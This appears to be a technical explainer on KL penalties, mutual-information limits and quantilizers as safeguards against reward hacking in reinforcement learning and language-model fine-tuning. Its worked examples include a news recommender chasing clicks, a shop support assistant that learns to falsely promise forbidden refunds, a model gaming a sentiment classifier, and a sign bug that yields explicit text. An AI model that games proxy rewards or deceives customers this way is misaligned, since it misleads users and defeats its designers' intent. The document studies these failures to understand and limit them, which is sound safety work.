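# Limiting the information a policy uses: KL-regularized and information-theoretic reinforcement learning as a route to safer, more controllable agents

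## What does it mean to limit the information a policy uses?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high score. Most work in the field tries to maximize that score. A smaller body of work also sets a limit, measured in units of information, on how much the agent's actions depend on what it observes or on how far its behaviour moves from some reference behaviour. Researchers have proposed both limits as safety measures, reasoning that an agent confined to simple or familiar behaviour is less likely to find an extreme way of scoring that its designers never wanted. Developers of language models routinely use the second limit.

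Consider, as an example, a program that picks the top story on a news site. At each visit, it receives observations (the hour, the device, and what the reader opened before) and chooses a story, which is its action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into choices. Policies are usually random, so given the same observations, the program might show the budget story with probability 0.7 and the celebrity divorce with probability 0.3. After each choice, the program receives a number called the reward, and training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely.

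The site's owners want readers to leave better informed. Nobody can measure that at every visit, so the program trains on clicks. Informed readers are the true reward here, and clicks are the proxy reward. The two probably rise and fall together as long as the program chooses roughly as the human editors used to. Under enough pressure for clicks, the program fills the page with alarming headlines, and clicks increase while readers end up less well informed than when the editors chose. This pattern, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls below what the starting behaviour achieved, is called reward hacking. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, list real examples, including link-selecting agents on social media that raised click-through but also affected people in ways their designers never sought, and policies that score well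 in a simulator by exploiting its errors.

We can limit either the inputs or the outputs of such a program. A limit on inputs restricts how much the choice of story may depend on the observations, measured by the mutual information between observations and actions. A limit on outputs restricts how far the choices may drift from a base policy, here the editors' old habits, measured by the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. *Robust Predictable Control*, a paper on input limits, gives the example of a lane-keeping system that may receive millions of bits from a car's camera but needs only a few bits about how the car is positioned in its lane to steer.

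### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Both quantities build on entropy, which measures how uncertain a random outcome is before anyone sees it. For an action $A$ with probabilities $p(a)$,

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a).$$

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2, and in nats, each about 1.44 bits, if they are natural. Suppose the site has only two kinds of story, sober and lurid, and the editors ran a lurid story on one visit in eight. The entropy of their choice is $\tfrac18\log_2 8 + \tfrac78\log_2\tfrac87$, or about 0.54 bits. A program that picks between them by tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that always runs the same kind has an entropy of zero.

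KL divergence compares two policies. It is the expected log-ratio of the probabilities they give to an action, averaged over the behaviour of the policy under examination:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

If training raises the program's probability of running the lurid story from the editors' one in eight to one in two, its KL divergence from the editors' policy is $\tfrac12\log_2 4 + \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac47$, or about 0.60 bits. Swapping the two policies gives 0.46 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A program that always runs the lurid story has a divergence of 3 bits. If the editors never ran it, the divergence would be infinite for any program that sometimes did. Tishby and Polani point out this property in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, where they give these definitions.

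Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence in terms of an observer who watches the actions to work out which of two policies produced them. It is the amount of evidence the observer should expect to gather when the trained policy is the source. At 0.60 bits per visit, ten independent visits yield about 6 bits, or odds of roughly 60 to 1.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

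$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S),$$

where $S$ is the state, meaning whatever the agent observes when it acts. Let half of all visits come in the morning and half in the evening, and let the program run a lurid story on a quarter of the morning visits and three quarters of the evening ones. Over the whole day lurid stories make up half, so a person who does not know the hour faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the next story. A person who knows the hour faces 0.81 bits. The program therefore uses 0.19 bits of information about the hour per choice.

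### How the two limits are related

The appendix of *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) contains a short proof that relates the two quantities. The proof uses a base policy $\pi_0(a)$ whose action probabilities are the same in every state. Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the trained policy, $p(s)$ is how often it meets each state, and $\pi(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ is its average behaviour over all states.

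Mutual information is itself an average KL divergence, from the policy's behaviour in each state to its own average behaviour:

$$I(S;A) = \sum_s p(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Now put the base policy in the denominator instead. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi(a)$ inside the logarithm splits the result into two parts:

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0\big) = I(S;A) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot)\,\|\,\pi_0\big).$$

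The last term is a KL divergence, and KL divergences are never negative. Dropping it gives the inequality:

$$I(S;A) \;\le\; \sum_s p(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0\big).$$

We can check this with the news program. Its behaviour differs from the editors' one-in-eight rate by 1.49 bits in the evening and 0.08 bits in the morning, an average of 0.79 bits. This equals the 0.19 bits of information its behaviour carries about the hour plus the 0.60 bits by which its all-day average differs from the editors' rate.

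Penalizing the KL divergence from a base policy that does not see the state also penalizes an upper bound on the information about the state that the agent uses. The bound is exact when the base policy equals the trained policy's average over states. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov et al., 2020) similarly shows that, for an agent with many tasks, the best base policy that does not know the task is a weighted mixture of the policies for the separate tasks.

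A designer can also limit how much information passes from the observations into the agent's internal representation, an approach called the information bottleneck. This limits the actions too, because of the data-processing inequality. If the actions depend on the observations only through the representation, they cannot carry more information about the observations than the representation does. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality in its work on agents that must adapt to hidden conditions.

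The proof linking the two limits requires a base policy that ignores the state. In Galashov and colleagues' more general version, the base policy has access to part of the agent's history, and the KL divergence bounds only the information the agent takes from the rest. A language model's base policy usually receives the same prompt as the model in training, so the KL penalty doesn't limit how much the answer depends on the prompt. Even a model with zero KL divergence from its base uses all the prompt information that the base uses.

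The reverse inequality does not hold either. The program that shows everyone the lurid story uses no information about its readers, but its KL divergence from the editors' policy is 3 bits.

Mutual information also doesn't measure how much is at stake. If an agent behaves normally except in one recognisable situation that comes up once in a thousand steps, the mutual information is about 0.011 bits per step, whether the exception is obeying a stop command or disabling the alarm.

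### Where the idea comes from

The use of KL divergence as a penalty comes partly from control engineering. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* penalizes a controller for the KL divergence between how a system moves under control and how it moves when left alone, mainly because this makes the optimal control problem much easier to solve. Todorov's *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009) gives the example of a fair coin that incurs a penalty of 1 each time it lands heads, and that the controller may bias. Leaving the coin alone incurs an average penalty of 0.5. Forcing tails every time removes that penalty but adds a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. The best choice is heads with probability 0.27, which brings the expected penalty plus the KL divergence to 0.38. The controller cannot produce a transition that has zero probability in the uncontrolled system.

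Another motive for limiting information comes from biology. Tishby and Polani start from the observation that an organism needs substantial resources to process information, and look for the best trade-off between the reward it can collect and the bandwidth it needs to collect it. They measure information over the whole future course of behaviour, counting the information in the environment's responses as well as in the agent's decisions.

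*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) explains why the penalty should be a logarithm. It treats a decision as a penalized change from prior behaviour to final behaviour. The penalty for a change should depend only on its probability, the penalties for successive changes should add up, and the order of the penalties should follow the order of the probabilities. Only a multiple of the logarithm meets these conditions, and averaging the extra penalty gives the KL divergence. Under this penalty, a decision-maker with no resources keeps its prior behaviour, and one with unlimited resources always picks the best option.

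*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) explicitly addresses untrustworthy rewards, which the work above did not. It trained neural networks to write melodies and to propose drug-like molecules. A network trained only on existing melodies tends to wander, so *Sequence Tutor* added rewards for following rules of music theory. Because hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", it also penalised KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as more pleasing than the original network's.

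Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to learning from human feedback. People picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and the team then trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to raise the reward model's score $r$ minus a charge for drifting from the base policy:

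$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. They gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied, it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, and it preserves coherence, which the human raters of style were not there to judge.

Another experiment left out the KL penalty and used a classifier of product reviews as the proxy reward for cheerful text. The model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. In the published samples, the same string follows three unrelated passages, so the policy had apparently stopped using its prompt. Limiting the policy's inputs would therefore have done little to prevent this reward hacking. With the KL penalty, which limits outputs,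 the text stayed readable.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the same history of the objective, from "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control" to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The objective is still commonly used. Like Jaques and colleagues, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the penalty because a policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model.

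### The safety hope, and three meanings of control

Cohen and colleagues sum up the hope for output limits as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", but they argue against it, at least for base policies that merely imitate trusted people. In its strongest form, the hope is that if a catastrophe is unlikely under the base policy, it will stay unlikely under a policy kept close to the base policy in KL divergence, however badly the reward is specified. If the base policy were a trusted one, such as the conduct of careful people, the agent could get better at its task and still avoid disasters that nobody had thought to write down.

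Limiting the information a policy takes from its inputs may make it safer if, as *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) suggests, risky behaviour tends to need more information. For example, overtaking requires close attention to other cars. A driving policy trained to use few bits does not overtake, and it leaves a larger gap to the car in front.

Both hopes depend on which behavior the limit keeps the agent close to. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model was then trained to get the lowest human ratings while staying close to natural language, and it wrote sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, but did not prevent the explicit content.

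People who call such agents more controllable may mean any of three things. The first is that the policy is predictable, so someone who knows its base policy, or has watched it for a while, can say what it will do next. KL divergence comes close to measuring this directly, since it is the average extra surprise, in bits, for a forecaster who expects the base policy.

A policy is adjustable if its designers can change its behaviour by roughly the amount they intend. The penalty strength $\beta$ seems to give them only imprecise control. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, they had to vary $\beta$ during training to reach a target KL divergence.

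A policy is correctable if it responds when people step in to stop, overrule or retrain it. Neither limit is designed to ensure this, and a tight limit on inputs can work against it. A stop command reaches the agent as an observation, so a policy that uses no information from its observations can't respond to it. An output limit preserves the base policy's response to the command, whether or not that response is to obey. Correction can also fail for reasons outside the policy. The sign bug ran to the end of training because the researchers were asleep. They later suggested that any of the human raters should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can by pulling a cord.

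## How does a KL penalty change what an agent learns to do?

Ziegler and colleagues trained their model to maximize a reward minus $\beta$ times a log-ratio. This objective has an exact best policy, which a few lines of algebra produce. For a fixed prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of reply $y$. Averaged over the trained policy's replies, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

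Take the base policy, multiply each probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, and divide by the total $Z$ so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To see that this policy is the best one, solve the definition for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$, and substitute it into the objective. The base policy cancels, leaving

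$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof. *BASIS* (2026) gets the same answer by setting the derivative of the objective to zero and noting that the objective is concave, so the stationary point is the global maximum.

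### An example with three replies

Suppose a shop trains a support assistant using customer ratings as the proxy reward. A customer asks to return opened headphones, which the shop doesn't allow. The base policy refuses politely with probability 0.70, offers a repair with probability 0.29, and promises a refund with probability 0.01. Customers rate these responses 0, 1 and 5, respectively. The best policy at each of three penalty strengths is as follows.

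| Policy | Refuse | Offer repair | Promise refund | KL divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% | 0.16 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 23.5% | 26.5% | 49.9% | 1.67 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.3% | 1.0% | 98.7% | 4.48 |

Halving $\beta$ twice takes the false promise from a rarity to near certainty. The ratio of two replies' probabilities explains why, because $Z$ cancels out of it:

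$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to find the $\beta$ at which one reply becomes more likely than another under the best policy. In the shop, the promise becomes the most likely reply once $\beta$ falls below about 1.18. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, a reward advantage of only 0.1 makes one of two replies more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, even if both are equally likely under the base policy. If two replies earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the base policy, whatever $\beta$ is.

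The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is positive for any finite reward, so every reply that the base policy allows keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as protection against collapse onto a single action. It is also a safety weakness, because the penalty never rules out a bad reply that the base policy might give. A reply with zero base probability stays at zero, but a language model's output layer gives every string at least a tiny probability. To remove a reply altogether, the designers would have to recognise it and give it a reward of minus infinity.

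### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes this precise for rewards that are never positive by treating $e^{r(y)}$ as the probability that a reply meets some standard. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at $\beta = 1$ the best policy is the base policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

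The shop's ratings fit this scheme if we subtract 5 from each, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The rewards become −5, −4 and 0, and at $\beta = 1$ the likelihoods are 0.007, 0.018 and 1. The shop could then get the trained policy's behaviour without any training, by drawing replies from the base policy and keeping every promise of a refund, 1.8% of the repair offers and 0.7% of the refusals. It would keep about one reply in fifty, and half of those would be promises.

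In this picture, $\beta$ sets how much weight the evidence gets. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if a second, independent customer had given the same ratings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise notes that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update.

The Bayesian paper goes further and argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for adjusting language models. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and exploration is complete. Some methods that aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning also move a model toward a target distribution, and they work about as well as penalized training. The paper therefore attributes the success of both to the target distribution. It also separates two ways to fail: choosing the wrong target and not reaching it.

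That distinction matters more for safety than the choice of framework. The assistant at $\beta = 0.5$ has updated correctly on evidence that promising refunds is good, so better optimization wouldn't help. Proponents of the Bayesian reading acknowledge that it doesn't explain why, in one large set of experiments, expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little guidance on choosing $\beta$.

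### Entropy regularization as a special case

Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward a policy for staying random, a practice known as entropy regularization. It is a KL penalty with a uniform base policy. If there are $n$ possible actions, each with base probability $1/n$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log n - H(\pi),$$

so penalizing the KL divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. The best policy is then proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ alone.

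With a uniform base policy, as in entropy regularization, the shop's three replies would start out equally likely, and at $\beta = 2$ the assistant would promise the refund 82% of the time instead of 9%. Entropy regularization keeps behaviour varied, which helps an agent explore, but it doesn't encode which behaviour is normal, and even the variety depends on tuning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward a single outcome to maximizing expected reward itself. A KL penalty opposes that pressure but doesn't remove it.

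### From single replies to whole episodes

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and other agents also act in steps. The probability of an episode is a product of per-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. This gives the chain rule for KL divergence, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write as

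$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. If the agent acts in an environment, the environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel from the ratio. Only the agent's choices count.

Suppose the shop's refusals and repair offers both begin with "Sorry", while the promise begins with "Sure". At $\beta = 1$, the probability of "Sure" rises from 1% to 50%, which contributes 1.61 nats. After "Sorry", the policy is more likely to offer the repair than before, a divergence of 0.12 nats. The assistant says "Sorry" only half the time, so this contributes 0.06 nats, for a total of 1.67 nats, as in the table.

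The total KL divergence for an episode doesn't show how the change is spread over the steps. A thousand tokens with 0.01 nats each add up to 10 nats, while raising one choice's probability from 1% to 100% adds only 4.6. The chain rule averages each step's divergence over the histories that the trained policy produces. So if training makes an assistant start its reply with "Sure", it can finish the sentence exactly as the base policy would and incur no further penalty. Nearly all of the divergence then comes from the first word.

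### Why the direction matters

Swapping the two policies in the KL divergence gives a different penalty. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is large if the trained policy often does what the base policy rarely does. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ is large if the trained policy drops something the base policy often did. With this reversed penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{rev}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

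as Tang and Munos show, where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one.

In the shop, the reversed penalty gives the false promise a probability of 58%, 79% and 89% at $\beta = 2$, $1$ and $0.5$, compared with 9%, 50% and 99% for the usual direction. When the penalty is weak, the reversed direction preserves some of the old replies better, but even at $\beta = 2$ it gives a rare reply most of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that it can also put probability on replies the base policy never gives, if they earn the highest reward. A designer who wants to keep an agent from unfamiliar behaviour therefore needs the usual direction, but some popular training code applies something closer to the reversed one.

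### Estimating the penalty during training

The number of possible replies is far too large to sum over, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from the replies they sample. With $\rho = \pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$, the common estimators for a sampled reply or token are

$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence, but single values vary a lot and can be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a lower-variance estimator for this reason. The estimator $k_3$ also averages to the KL divergence and is never negative, while the average of $k_2$ generally differs from the KL divergence. For the shop's policy at $\beta = 1$, the three replies give $k_1$ values of −1.09, −0.09 and 3.91, and $k_3$ values of 0.88, 0.004 and 2.93. Weighted by the policy's probabilities,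 both sets average 1.67.

An accurate estimate doesn't guarantee accurate training, because training uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy changes the penalty. The gradient of an average over sampled replies has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

The first part comes from changes in the estimate for a given reply, and the second from changes in which replies the policy samples. Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives only the second part, while adding it to the loss, which the software differentiates and minimizes, gives only the first.

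For $k_1$, the first part averages to zero, so $k_1$ gives the correct gradient in the reward but only noise in the loss. With $k_3$ in the loss, the average gradient is that of the reversed divergence at each token. With $k_3$ in the reward, it is the correct gradient minus the gradient of the reversed divergence, so part of the penalty pushes the policy away from its base. Tang and Munos also show that $k_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single choice, even though its average is wrong. For a whole reply, any such token-by-token loss omits each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens.

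Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations of $k_1$ and $k_3$ by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Result in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable, highest accuracy |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
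| $k_3$ in the reward | Partly pushes away from the base | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ tried |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Reversed divergence, token by token | Stable, lower accuracy |

At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics than the one trained with $k_3$ in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions outside its training domain. For the Llama model, the corresponding gains were 16% and 4%.

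Tang and Munos found a smaller effect when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with $\beta = 0.001$. The correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar rewards for a given KL divergence. They suspect the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction because the policy stayed close to its base. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, so the two policies began far apart. The correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while $k_3$ in the loss reduced it little. The error therefore seems to matter most when a policy has drifted far, which is when a safety limit would need to work.

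GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt, uses $k_3$ in the loss. According to *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, nearly every GRPO implementation still has this error, and the penalty can "barely" regularize even with a reasonable $\beta$. The guide recommends moving the penalty to the reward and reporting which estimator a project used and where.

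*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large language model, describes another fix, which multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio between the current policy's probability for a token and the probability under the slightly older policy that sampled it. The ratio equals one if the policy hasn't changed since, but its derivative isn't zero, so it supplies the missing part of the gradient. Without the correction, a token that the trained policy has made a thousand times rarer than the base gets a weight of about a thousand whenever it is sampled. The correction works token by token. Shah and colleagues note that an equivalent correction for whole replies would have high variance when replies are long.

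Large training runs often update the policy while other machines are still sampling from older versions of it. In that setting, none of the four combinations of estimator and placement gives the correct gradient, but $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss both stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

Even with a correct gradient, the strength of the penalty must also be chosen. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that penalties up to $\beta = 0.1$ did not prevent performance from eventually collapsing during long training, while $\beta = 1$ kept training stable but stopped the model from improving. This happened with both $k_3$ and $k_2$, although $k_2$ has the better gradient.

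### Setting the limit and moving the base

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. If the shop doubled all its ratings to 0, 2 and 10, the assistant at $\beta = 1$ would promise a refund 99% of the time instead of 50%. An adaptive $\beta$, which Ziegler and colleagues used in some experiments, compensates for this. The training program raises $\beta$ when the KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

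A KL budget caps the divergence directly, so the agent maximizes expected reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le C$. If the budget binds, the best policy has the same exponential form as before, with $\beta$ set so that the divergence equals $C$. For the shop, a budget of 1 nat corresponds to $\beta\approx 1.17$ and a 34% chance of the false promise. Doubling the ratings changes the matching $\beta$ but not the behaviour. A budget therefore limits the drift even if the proxy reward turns out to contain enormous values, whereas a fixed penalty does not. Cohen and colleagues used such budgets in their experiments.

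Training algorithms often include another limit that is easy to confuse with these. Proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm, restricts how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, but many small updates can still move it far from the base policy.

Some developers also move the base during training. In *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed base hinders the policy as it improves, because the penalty comes to dominate the training signal. They periodically replace the base with a recent copy of the trained policy. They also apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples whose proxy reward looks least trustworthy, judging by how much higher the proxy ranks them than two other reward models do. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the policy as the base. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates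 Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) study resetting the base as a way to steer training toward regions where the proxy reward is more accurate.

After a reset, the KL penalty measures divergence from the newly trained policy instead of the original one. If training reaches its optimum and then restarts from there with the same reward and the same $\beta$, the second round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again. After $k$ such rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round with penalty strength $\beta/k$. In Bayesian terms, the agent has counted the same evidence $k$ times. For the shop, two rounds at $\beta = 1$ raise the probability of the false promise to 99%. The KL divergence measured in the second round is only 0.63 nats, because the base for that round already makes the promise half the time.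 The divergence from the original assistant is 4.48 nats.

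## How much does a small KL divergence limit the chance of a disaster?

The shop's support assistant went from promising a forbidden refund in 1% of its replies to promising it in half of them, at a KL divergence of only 1.67 nats. The chain rule puts a ceiling on such increases. Take any event, such as an episode ending in disaster. Let $p$ be its probability under the base policy and $y$ its probability under the trained policy. We can describe an episode in two stages: whether the event happens, and then everything else about the episode. The total KL divergence is the sum of the divergences of the two stages, and the second can't be negative, so

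$$y\log\frac{y}{p} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, applies the same inequality to correct answers instead of disasters. The inequality then gives the smallest KL divergence from the base model at which a policy could reliably solve a problem that the base model rarely solves.

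An event that is impossible under the base policy therefore stays impossible under any finite KL budget. But the disasters to worry about with a language model are rare rather than impossible, and the inequality limits those much less tightly.

### One event in a million

For small $p$, the left side is very nearly $y\log(1/p) - H(y)$, where $H(y)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $y$. If the base policy causes the disaster once in a million episodes, $\log(1/p)$ is 13.8 nats. The highest disaster probability $y$ that a KL budget $C$ allows is then the solution of $13.8\,y - H(y) = C$.

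| KL budget $C$ (nats) | Highest $y$ allowed | $y\log(1/p)$ | $H(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.165 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.314 | 0.314 |
| 2.3 | 20% | 2.807 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 76% | 10.547 | 0.547 |

In each row, the third column minus the fourth gives the budget. A budget of 13.8 nats or more allows the disaster in every episode. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation to find how much an adversary with a KL budget could raise the chance that an environment keeps an agent stuck in one state.

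Making a disaster rarer under the base policy does little to lower the ceiling on its probability under the trained policy. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) shows that, when the KL divergence is at most $C$ nats, this ceiling approaches $C/\log(1/p)$ as the base probability $p$ shrinks. At 1 nat, a disaster that happens once in a trillion episodes under the base policy could still happen in 4.3% of episodes under the trained one. The paper also shows that the probability of a rare event can grow far less under limits on a family of stricter measures, which includes the chi-squared divergence.

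To keep the chance of the one-in-a-million disaster below one in a thousand, a designer needs a KL budget of about 0.006 nats for the whole episode. Per-token limits must be extremely tight to achieve this because they add up over the reply, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also shows. At 0.01 nats per token, a thousand-token reply can use 10 nats, which raises the maximum chance of disaster to 76%.

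A policy can reach this ceiling exactly by behaving like the base policy in every respect except how often it causes the disaster. Training produces this policy if the proxy reward mistakenly gives a fixed bonus for the disaster and is otherwise constant. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, a bonus of $11.6\,\beta$ raises the chance of disaster from one in a million to 9.5%. A policy that diverges from the base policy in other ways, such as having a friendlier tone, may leave the chance of disaster unchanged.

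The hope that unlikely disasters "remain very unlikely", as Cohen and colleagues put it, is therefore justified only if the budget is very small compared with $\log(1/p)$. A budget fourteen times smaller than $\log(1/p)$ still lets a one-in-a-million event happen almost one time in ten.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a stricter kind of limit in 2015, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market that has no reason to care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks actions by their expected proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of the base policy's actions. Leaving aside an action that straddles the threshold, its probabilities are

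$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $q=1$, this is the base policy. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the base policy sometimes takes.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. So if $c(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of,

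$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a).$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of its base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a hundred times. The same limits apply to the chance of a disaster, which equals the expected cost when the cost is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The top tenth of the shop assistant's replies consists of all the false refund promises, which make up 1% of all replies, and enough repair offers to fill the other 9%. The 0.1-quantilizer therefore falsely promises a refund 10% of the time and offers a repair 90% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base is 1.25 nats, and the policy that earns the highest ratings within that KL budget makes the false promise 40% of the time.

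The KL-limited policy also earns an average rating of 2.3, against 1.4 for the quantilizer and 0.34 for the base policy. Which policy is best for the shop depends on how much harm a false promise does. If each one does as much harm as losing 10 rating points, the average net rating is 0.24 for the base policy, 0.40 for the quantilizer and −1.7 for the KL-limited policy. If the harm is 20 points, the quantilizer's net rating falls to −0.6, and the shop would do better with the base policy.

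Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal under a worst-case limit on hidden cost. Suppose a designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative, and requires its expected value to be at most $1/q$ times the base policy's, whatever the cost turns out to be. A policy that gave some action more than $1/q$ times its base probability would break this rule if the whole cost lay on that action, so every acceptable policy must keep each action at or below that cap. A quantilizer earns the most expected proxy reward under these caps because it gives the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability as its cap allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to one.

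The assumption that costs are never negative means that an action may be worse than the proxy reward indicates, but not better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, relaxes this a little. If the proxy overstates the true reward by at most $k$ on average under the base policy, and never understates it by more than $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\text{true}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\text{proxy}] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

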